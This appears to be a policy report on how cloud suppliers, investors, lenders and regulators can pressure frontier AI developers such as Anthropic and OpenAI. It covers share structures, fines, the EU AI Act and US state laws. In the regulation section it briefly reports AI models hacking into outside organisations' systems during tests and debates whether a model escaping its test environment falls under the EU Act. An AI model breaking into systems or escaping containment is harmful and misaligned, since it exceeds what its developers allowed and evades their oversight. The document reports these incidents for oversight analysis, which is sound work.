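A supplier can press hardest if it has many other customers and can end the contract soon. Nvidia meets the first condition because many buyers want its chips. SpaceX will meet the second in early 2027. It gets a third of its revenue from Anthropic, but may be able to find another use for the capacity. Amazon has a large and varied business, but its contract with Anthropic runs for almost another ten years, and a dispute would reduce the value of its shares in Anthropic.

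### Cloud companies between governments and developers

Governments can also use cloud companies to enforce rules on developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes four tasks for companies that sell computing power: protecting models from theft, keeping records of large customers, checking what those customers do, and cutting off customers that break the rules. A regulator could then reach hundreds of developers through a few cloud companies.

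Much of this would not require reading a customer's data. A cloud company already knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and patterns of use can help it distinguish a large training run from ordinary service to users. For example, suppose a customer runs 100,000 chips for 100 days and each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is

100,000 × 100 × 86,400 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ calculations.

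A 2023 executive order by President Biden set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so this run would have counted. But a cloud company that sees only its own machines can miss a run divided among several clouds. Using several suppliers therefore reduces cloud companies' bargaining power and also makes it harder for them to monitor training, unless they or a regulator combine their records.

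US law does little to make cloud companies check or stop their customers' training runs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a very powerful model. The reporting requirement was based on an order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked a year later. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess customers who could train such models and to be able to shut down their work, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The export rule of November 2026 gives cloud companies a reason to find out who uses their chips, since they may need a licence to serve Chinese customers. None of these measures requires an American cloud company to check or stop an American developer's training run.

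European law has done more to help customers leave. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, cloud companies can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch, and must help with the move. The Act relaxes some duties for custom-built services, which may include parts of the largest AI contracts, and it doesn't help customers who can't find spare chips elsewhere.

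Cloud companies have reasons to resist a larger role. They would have to inspect customers who are also competitors, as Google would with Anthropic, and might use what they learned to improve their own products. Anthropic already tells investors that its cloud partners can see its prices and commercial terms. An independent body could collect the records instead, but it would still need the cloud companies to stop a customer. If a developer trains on its own machines, as Google does, a regulator would have to get the records from the developer.

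## Investors' money and control rights

Unlike a cloud company, an investor can't switch off the machines a developer is using and can only refuse to pay for the next ones. As AI gets more expensive, investors may gain power, depending on how much a developer has to raise, how many investors compete to supply it, and what rights the money buys.

Suppose a developer needs $20 billion, and a fund that could provide $6 billion of it insists on an outside safety test. If investors offer $60 billion in total, the developer can turn the fund down and still have $54 billion available. If they offer only $24 billion, the developer would be $2 billion short without the fund, so it has to accept the test, find another investor or shrink its plans. If the developer instead needs $40 billion and investors offer $120 billion, the fund is still easy to replace, even though the developer needs twice as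 much money.

### Anthropic's record share sale

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 with the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. It priced the shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The main sale raised $81.3 billion, of which about $2 billion went to the founders. The banks that ran the sale then bought more shares under an option, and seven chip and cloud companies bought shares in a separate private placement.

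| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New shares in the main sale | 956.4 million | $79.4 billion |
| Shares sold by the founders | 23.6 million | $2.0 billion |
| Extra shares under the banks' option | 147.0 million | $12.2 billion |
| Private placement | 313.3 million | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1,440.3 million | about $119.5 billion |

Investors ordered more than $615 billion of Anthropic shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Ends Lower*, and over half of the nearly 1,200 firms that bid got nothing. Anthropic could have lost about 85% of the orders and still sold the $93.5 billion of shares it sold outside the placement. The real margin was probably smaller, since investors who expect to get only part of an order often ask for more than they want. But no single fund could have set conditions. Bankers told investors that Anthropic would give priority to its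 existing backers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion to top SpaceX’s record debut*.

Investors had seemed to be gaining ground a few weeks earlier. In early October prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers (2026). They lowered this to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, and to $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell on 5 November. Anthropic then sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The change in mood affected the price but not the founders' control of the company, which was in both the September draft of the prospectus and the final version.

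Anthropic also needed the money less urgently than its losses suggest. In the first nine months of 2026 it lost about $104 billion on revenue of $33.24 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Most of that loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, and of related contracts. If a $1 billion loan can be exchanged for shares worth $1 billion and the share price then quadruples, the company owes shares worth $4 billion and records a $3 billion loss, although it has paid out no cash. Excluding these changes, Anthropic had an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) puts its revenue for all of 2025 at only $4.59 billion.

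The main sale and the placement raised Anthropic's cash and short-term investments from $131.8 billion to $237.2 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s Cash Pile Tops Amazon And Nvidia Combined After Record IPO*. The banks' extra shares bring this to about $249 billion. Anthropic's spending commitments are just over $70 billion in the next 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030, Business Today reports. If its revenue covered only its other costs and the later payments were spread evenly over the period, its cash would last until about the spring of 2029. Anthropic may want to expand faster, but it can wait for a good moment to raise more money from investors.

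### Five classes of shares

Private investors often negotiate a veto over decisions such as selling the company or issuing new shares. These vetoes usually end when the company goes public and the investors' special shares become ordinary ones. According to the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic has five classes of shares, which separate voting rights from rights to profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
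|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through a joint company | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

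The founders own only about 10% of Anthropic, but their Class F share keeps its voting majority however many other shares the company issues. Four of the seven founders can decide how that share votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A founder who sells too many shares can lose their say in that decision, and the arrangement starts to end once only two founders or their successors remain. The board would then split into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, as KSL reports, so investors would still need several years to replace all the directors.

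The trust elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees, who include former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, have no financial stake in Anthropic. Class A and Class F shareholders elect the other three directors, and the founders can outvote the public in those elections too. Investors therefore cannot replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei, by winning a vote of ordinary shareholders.

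Stockholders may also be able to weaken the trust by changing its powers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could do this without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this a failsafe and said the required majority would grow over time. A post titled *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

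The trust's power over the board has since grown. Time reported in 2024 that Anthropic had tied this power to fundraising milestones, so raising money reduced investors' influence over the board. The trust was due to gain the right to choose three of five directors by November 2024, but its appointees became a majority only in April 2026, according to Kingston, a professor of business ethics. The listing may also have affected the failsafe. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards the required majority, other investors cannot use the failsafe without the founders. If it doesn't count, large shareholders may still be able to override the trust.

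On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times. The share structure makes it easier for him to resist investors who want faster releases. It would also help him resist those who want more safety testing or think he is breaking his promise.

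### Suppliers that own shares

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, but neither has a vote, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Amazon has invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including its part of the placement. Anthropic's cloud contracts require it to pay each company at least several times what that company has invested, and both companies also take a fee when customers buy Claude through their clouds.

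Some contracts limit how much of Anthropic these suppliers can own. If Google's full purchase would exceed an ownership threshold, its agreement lets it receive fewer shares and turns the rest of the money into a note, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon's stake would rise to 23.6% if it converted all its convertible notes, but it chose not to waive a cap on converting them. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, says the stakes create deep conflicts of interest. Suppliers may accept non-voting shares partly to avoid more trouble with competition authorities.

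Amazon could still threaten to sell its shares. It has 1.94 billion, about 1.7 times as many as Anthropic and its founders sold in the IPO, and selling them quickly would probably push the price down. That would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by issuing new shares and would hurt employees who own stock. But Amazon would also lose money on its own shares, and it has to keep them for six months to a year after the listing. If it later sold them to an unrelated buyer, they would generally become voting Class A shares, but the founders would still have 50.1% of the votes.

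### OpenAI still has to ask

OpenAI's finances better support the view that investors gain power as developers need more money. In the third quarter of 2026, it had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of employee pay in shares. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reports these figures and says OpenAI's latest funding round reached $15 billion, which would cover about four months of such losses. OpenAI presumably still has some of the $122 billion it raised in March, but it raised more only eight months later.

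The investors who funded OpenAI in the autumn got a lower price than it had wanted. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $15 billion buys about 1.2% of the company, compared with about 1.1% at the $1.4 trillion OpenAI first sought. Giving up this slightly larger share was a much smaller concession than giving up control would have been. The terms of the round are private, so investors may have secured other rights.

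The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. When the company restructured in October 2025, the foundation kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the directors, while Microsoft held about 27%. Later funding rounds have probably changed these percentages, but buying more shares would not let an investor choose the board.

OpenAI had planned to go public in 2026 but now expects to list in 2027 at the earliest. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the delay was to address safety concerns. The delay also means OpenAI has to keep raising money from a fairly small group. Investors in the current round include SoftBank, Sequoia Capital, Coatue Management and T. Rowe Price, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. A few large funds can agree on a condition more easily than thousands of public shareholders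 can. But OpenAI's investors hold shares they cannot easily sell, so they may hesitate to refuse money that the company needs to survive.

### Companies with a founder in charge

SpaceX raised $75 billion in its main share sale in June 2026, and more when its banks bought extra shares, but the listing left Elon Musk firmly in control. According to Nairametrics, the Saudi company Humain invested $3 billion in SpaceX's AI business, then called xAI, as part of a $20 billion round before SpaceX took over the business. Humain expected its stake to become shares in SpaceX. It was a significant shareholder in xAI but owns a much smaller part of the combined company, so the merger probably reduced its influence.

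Google and Meta have long paid for AI research out of their profits. Their founders hold shares with ten votes each, which give Mark Zuckerberg a majority of the votes at Meta and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together about half at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Investors have therefore had little funding to withhold from either company and little chance of outvoting its founders.

Investors may be gaining leverage over Meta. Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that the company is seeking up to $95 billion from them. They could ask for something in return, though Meta could cut its spending if it disliked the terms. Shareholder votes have had little success in changing Meta's policies, and for years the company resisted activists who raised policy issues at its annual meetings. Outside claims have cost it more, and in August 2026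 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

### What Microsoft could do in November 2023

OpenAI's investors had few formal rights in November 2023, but they still got the chief executive they wanted. The nonprofit board that then controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. Its directors had no legal duty to increase profits for shareholders. Altman returned as chief executive five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's employees, many of whom owned valuable shares. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss him, left the board.

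Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board and no vote on its members. It could not remove the directors or order them to take Altman back. But within three days it offered jobs to him and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to use its technology, so it could have continued much of the work with the same people.

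If the board had refused to give way, it would therefore have kept a company with almost no staff, while Microsoft might have gained most of a leading research team. Microsoft's money had helped it get into this position, but its strongest threat was to hire people whom OpenAI could not replace. If the employees had supported the board, Microsoft would have had much less power over it.

This kind of pressure is likely to weaken if AI takes over research. A developer whose models can do most of the work could survive a walkout that would have destroyed OpenAI in 2023. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has such models yet. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, but the company still employed about 5,300 people, and writing code is only part of their jobs.

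The episode also worried Anthropic's investors and customers, who asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its public mission against profit. Israel told Time that this gives them "a flexibility, not a mandate." Shareholders would find it harder to sue directors for putting safety first, but he knew of no way for the public to sue them for neglecting safety.

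### Lenders do not need votes

A lender can have power over a company even if the founders control every vote. Loan contracts often include covenants, promises about how the borrower will run its business. A company might promise to keep a minimum amount of cash, limit its other debts or avoid selling important assets. If it breaks a covenant, the lender can often demand immediate repayment of the whole loan, though lenders frequently agree to wait in return for a fee or stricter terms.

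Suppose a developer owes $20 billion and has promised to keep at least $10 billion in cash. After a bad quarter it has only $8 billion. If the lender demands repayment, the developer is $12 billion short. The lender could offer to wait if the developer cancels a planned data centre, and the founders' special shares would not help them refuse. But if another bank will lend it the $12 billion, the developer can repay the first lender and ignore its demands.

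Anthropic has far more cash than the developer in this example, but a default on its chip leases could still make a lot of debt due at once. SpaceX has agreed to a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease AI chips and servers. Lenders gain power as developers borrow more through such deals, especially when interest rates are high and other lenders are nervous. The deals also give developers a good reason to pay off their debts from revenue if they can.

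A convertible note lets a lender become a shareholder. Until it converts the note, the lender is owed money and may have a lender's protections. Converting lets it profit from further growth but ends any such protections. If it converts into Class N shares, it gets no general vote in exchange.

Lenders and shareholders also want different things. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and owes $60 billion, leaving $40 billion for its shareholders. It can bet everything on a rushed project that is equally likely to make the company worth $200 billion or nothing.

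| | Without the project | If it succeeds | If it fails | Average with the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $40 billion | $140 billion | $0 | $70 billion |
| Lenders | $60 billion | $60 billion | $0 | $30 billion |
| Company | $100 billion | $200 billion | $0 | $100 billion |

On average the project adds nothing to the value of the company, but shareholders gain $30 billion at the lenders' expense. Lenders therefore have a reason to oppose reckless projects that shareholders would support. However, they are unreliable allies for people who worry about AI safety, because they want the developer to keep earning money and may object to delaying a profitable model for more tests. Neither shareholders nor lenders include harm to people outside the company in their calculations.

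### Which way investors would push

Most investors in frontier developers make more money if AI spreads quickly. Chip and cloud companies that own shares in a developer also profit when it buys more from them. Investors became more cautious about AI companies in November 2026, partly because they feared that the midterm elections would lead to new obstacles to building data centres. Giving investors more votes therefore might not help slow AI down.

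Some investors want developers to spend less, though usually for financial reasons. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital invested early in Anthropic, said the firm had reduced its exposure to AI infrastructure, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If many investors did the same, developers would have fewer chips and might progress more slowly. They might also release models sooner to replace the lost investment with revenue.

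Investors in several developers have different incentives from investors in only one. Coatue, Sequoia, Amazon and Nvidia have all invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor in both gains little when one takes customers from the other, and it might prefer that both spend less on racing. It could support a safety rule that applied to both, whereas an investor in only one would worry about its company falling behind. But competition authorities might object if shareholders pressed rival companies to slow down together.

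A few investors care about safety for its own sake. One of them, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded research on the risks of AI, is an investor in Anthropic. People like him had the most influence when the company was small and few others would invest. They cannot match the hundreds of billions of dollars that other investors now offer, so a threat to withhold their money would have little effect.

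Governments can also invest in AI developers. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, has put about $4.5 billion into Anthropic, and a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's funding round. A foreign state might want safer AI, but it might also want early access to models or a data centre on its territory. A rule that gave large investors more control would help these states as well as pension funds and safety-minded individuals.

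Anthropic's founders have strong financial interests. Each planned to sell about $260 million of stock in the IPO and keep a stake worth more than $18 billion. They have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which reduces but does not eliminate their personal gain from a higher share price. The structure lets them slow down when investors object, but also speed up when investors are worried, and no shareholder can stop them. People who trust the founders more than the market will see this as protection, while others will see it as too much power for a few people.

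OpenAI's planned listing will show what investors want from a company that needs their money more than Anthropic did. They may demand a weaker OpenAI Foundation instead of stronger safety rules. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked state attorneys general to change the October 2025 agreement that allowed its restructuring, if the company's structure made a listing difficult. In that case, investors' power would have helped loosen one of the few outside controls on the company.

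## Regulation and official approvals

Investors and suppliers can bargain with a developer only while it wants something from them. A legislature can impose duties on a developer that wants nothing from it, for as long as the courts can enforce them. But laws take a long time to pass, and officials often learn of a problem late. Five questions help to judge how much pressure a law can apply:

1. Which developers does it cover?
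2. Does it cover models that a developer uses only internally?
3. What can officials find out?
4. How large is the penalty compared with the developer's revenue?
5. When does it first apply?

The answers differ a good deal between the European Union's AI Act and the two best-known American state laws.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Any that offer a general-purpose model in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Those that train a model with over 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers, much as in California |
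| Internal models | Disputed | Yes | Largely as in California |
| What officials can find out | Almost anything they ask for, including through their own tests | Safety plans, summaries of internal risk assessments, serious incidents within 15 days | Safety plans, serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
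| First applies | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The governor of Illinois signed another law, SB 315, in mid-2026. It goes further than California's by requiring annual audits, but only from 2028.

### What Brussels can find out

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model passes 10²⁵ training operations, or once the developer knows that it will. Above that threshold, the AI Act presumes that a model could cause serious harm across the EU, and the developer must test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

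This can give officials a long warning. A training run that performs 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations over 100 days passes the threshold on the third day. If the developer plans to offer the model in Europe, the Commission should hear about it at least 11 weeks before training ends.

European Commission officials can request technical records, examine the model, question staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). They have also opened confidential channels for employees who want to report a violation. The AI Office first used its powers on 29 August 2026. It asked some of the most advanced developers about safety, outside testing and monitoring, and more than 30 companies about training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient,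 the office can test a model itself.

Even so, officials still rely heavily on what developers tell them. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the two companies told the Commission before the public knew that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had found its three cases by checking more than 140,000 of its own test runs, which no regulator could easily have done without the company's help. The Commission later decided that the companies' voluntary answers were not enough and demanded more, but by mid-October, three months after the Hugging Face break-in, it had found no violation and fined nobody, according to Hardwareluxx's German article *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

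The AI Office also has few staff and must compete with rich companies for experts. It plans to rely partly on a panel of scientists and on specialist safety firms. Supporters of the Act disagree about how the office should use its limited time. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, quotes a director at the Center for Democracy & Technology who doesn't want work on cyberattacks and loss of control to displace work on discrimination and other harms to rights.

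### Models that nobody outside can buy

Experts doubt that the Act covers the break-ins, because they happened during tests and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. A Commission official argued that the Act could apply if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this dispute as the first real test of the rules.

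A similar dispute is whether the EU AI Act covers finished models that a company uses only for its own work. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, examines the arguments on both sides. The Act covers a company that supplies an AI system "for own use in the Union", which seems to include internal use. But for general-purpose models, as distinct from the systems built around them, the Act mentions only placing them on the market. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, replies that frontier developers have to build a model into a system before their staff can use it.

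The Commission considers that a company places a model on the market if it uses the model internally for something essential to a product or service it provides to others, or in a way that affects the rights of people in the EU. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

Even on Pistillo's broader reading, the Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A developer might claim this exemption for a model that designs its successors. The claim would be weaker if the same model also wrote ordinary software or helped the legal department. A company can use a model internally long before releasing it, as OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

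California's SB 53 is clearer. A large developer must assess the catastrophic risks of using its models internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. State officials may therefore learn about a dangerous internal model earlier than their European counterparts, but the law does not let them forbid the model's use.

### What a fine would cost Anthropic

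The EU calculates its maximum fine from the previous financial year's turnover, which helps a company that is growing fast. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.59 billion, so a fine in 2026 could not exceed

0.03 × $4.59 billion ≈ $138 million.

In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $184 million a day. The largest possible fine was then about 0.2% of that revenue, annualized. The maximum will be much higher in 2027. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be $50.2 billion and the maximum fine will be about $1.5 billion, or 2.2% of the same annualized revenue.

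| Highest fine | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| New York, repeat violation | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| EU, in 2026 | $138 million | 18 hours |
| EU, in 2027 | about $1.5 billion | 8 days |

A fine set as a percentage of revenue keeps up with a developer's growth, though a year late, while a fixed fine matters less each year. Charging the fixed fine daily can help offset this. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill published by two members of Congress in June 2026, would have allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million.

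A developer may still find it profitable to break the rules. If an early release would earn it an extra $2 billion and it expects a 50% chance of a $1.5 billion fine, the expected fine is only $750 million. The Commission can also keep a model off the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). That is a bigger threat than a fine because it would take away the revenue itself.

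The EU may hesitate to use this power against an American company. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Using the power would also hurt European businesses that use Claude or ChatGPT. One campaigner told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone of enforcement for years. If so, developers will be less likely to believe later threats from a Commission that holds back at first.

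### Would a developer leave instead?

Suppose a developer gets 20% of its revenue from the EU. Leaving for a year would cost it 20% of its revenue, far more than the 3% fine. Releasing a model four weeks late would cost at most

0.20 × 4/52 ≈ 1.5%,

and probably much less, because most customers would keep paying for the older model. A short delay is therefore a more realistic alternative than withdrawal, and Bertuzzi expects that some advanced models may reach Europe a few weeks late while companies complete their compliance work.

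Companies have withheld particular products, however. In 2024 Meta kept its new image-reading Llama models out of the EU because it considered the rules unpredictable. OpenAI left Italy for about four weeks in 2023, after the Italian privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. It returned once it had given users more information and more control over their data. OpenAI made these changes because they were a smaller burden than losing Italy. A demand to stop using AI in research would be a far greater burden, and might make leaving worthwhile for a developer.

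A developer that left Europe could also keep using its best models in California, so threatening to expel it works better for demands about products than about internal research. California is harder to leave, since OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters and many of their staff there. At a debate in December, the head of a technology trade group warned that conflicting state rules could drive some services out of particular states, but he was mainly worried about smaller businesses (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

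### Eighteen months before the first audit

About 18 months separate the signing of the Illinois law from the start of 2028, when its audit requirement begins to apply. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling about every four months, that period contains

18 ÷ 4 = 4.5 doublings, and 2^4.5 ≈ 23.

Tasks that take a person two hours would grow into tasks that take about 45 hours. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would grow to only about 12 hours. This calculation compares a trend with a date and is not a prediction about the models of 2028, but it suggests that audit rules written in 2026 should not be tied to what today's models can do.

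Waiting gives auditors time to train and agree on methods, and gives companies a chance to improve their records before anyone inspects them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, argues that early decisions about a technology can shape it for decades. It also says officials should be able to update a law's thresholds, and even replace the measures behind them. A law with a distant start date can therefore still be useful if someone can revise it before then.

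Lawmakers can also postpone a rule's start date. The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, were due in August 2026, but an amendment postponed most of them to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028 (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). The rules for general-purpose models were not postponed, although developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

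### When an official has to say yes

An official whose approval a developer needs can put pressure on it just by waiting, because the delay hurts the developer. Officials who want to fine a developer must instead discover a violation, prove it and defend the decision in court.

In 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, which would make it easier to raise money. Because a charity controlled the business, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Its original plan would have ended the charity's control, but OpenAI dropped that part in May after talks with both offices.

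In October, Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection and California's signed an agreement with OpenAI. Between them they obtained several commitments:

- The charity, the OpenAI Foundation, still chooses the company's directors.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's safety committee can demand safeguards and can stop the release of a model.
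- The committee's chair may attend meetings of the company's board but may not be a member of it.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The attorneys general had so much influence because investors were waiting for OpenAI to restructure. SoftBank could cut its promised investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI had not done so by the end of the year. OpenAI couldn't switch to a friendlier attorney general, as it might switch cloud companies, so it was worth accepting any condition that cost less than the delay.

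Once the restructuring was complete, OpenAI had what it wanted. The attorneys general can still investigate and sue if it breaks its commitments, but they would need evidence, time and a willing judge. They would regain some of their earlier power if OpenAI asked to change the terms before selling shares to the public.

Few other developers face an approval like this. No charity owned Anthropic or Google, so neither had to negotiate over charitable assets before its stock-market listing. Both still need approval for moves such as large takeovers and new data centres, but the officials who grant it have narrower legal grounds for asking about AI safety. Officials may also ask for things that have little to do with public safety. For example, California's attorney general announced that he had secured OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state, which protects local jobs and tax revenue.

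### Washington's voluntary accord

The federal government has so far preferred promises to laws. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page that commits each company to controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent auditor and a board committee to oversee the work.

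The accord applies to models during training as well as after release, so its text covers internal work more clearly than the EU's Act does. But it contains no penalties and, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*, names no common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore choose an undemanding auditor. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the signatories accept that the accord's measures could later become law. Passing such a law would be easier while the companies are publicly committed to the measures.

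The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, might be able to enforce some of these promises sooner. It can sue companies that deceive their customers. If a developer advertised its outside audits and then didn't carry them out, the FTC could call that deception. In September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The FTC can make companies hand over documents, and its settlements often bind a company for 20 years. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking a settlement or a specific rule. Its leaders also answer to the president, who could discourage an investigation or use one against a company he disliked.

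### Who may regulate developers

The Trump administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered too burdensome. The White House then asked Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, which means overriding them with a federal law. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) quotes the White House's view that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", though they could still decide where data centres go and enforce general laws against fraud.

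None of this has repealed a state law, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to repeal one. But pressure can work without a court ruling. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued to block it. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced the law with a version that EPIC says lacks many of the original safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). In July the FTC, which is also investigating developers, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override parts of laws like Colorado's.

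Congress could settle the question with the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 that covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original version would stop states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed on 19 November that the federal law override only state laws that protect people less well. Under that version, Illinois could probably keep its audits if they were stricter than the federal ones.

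The earlier draft bill by the same two sponsors would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required audits every six months, but most of its duties for developers would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes such a freeze, at the debate that Keith covered. Companies that operate nationwide can fairly complain about conflicting state rules, but a freeze would also keep states from responding if the federal rules proved too weak.

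The Democrats' victory in the November elections makes a stricter federal law more likely. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's new version of her bill would add audits of recursive self-improvement, which would bring federal oversight to internal work that the EU may not reach. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. From January the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take a total of 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

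The president has set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it and that its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around the beginning of February 2027, a month after New York's law takes effect.

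## Emergency orders and government blacklists

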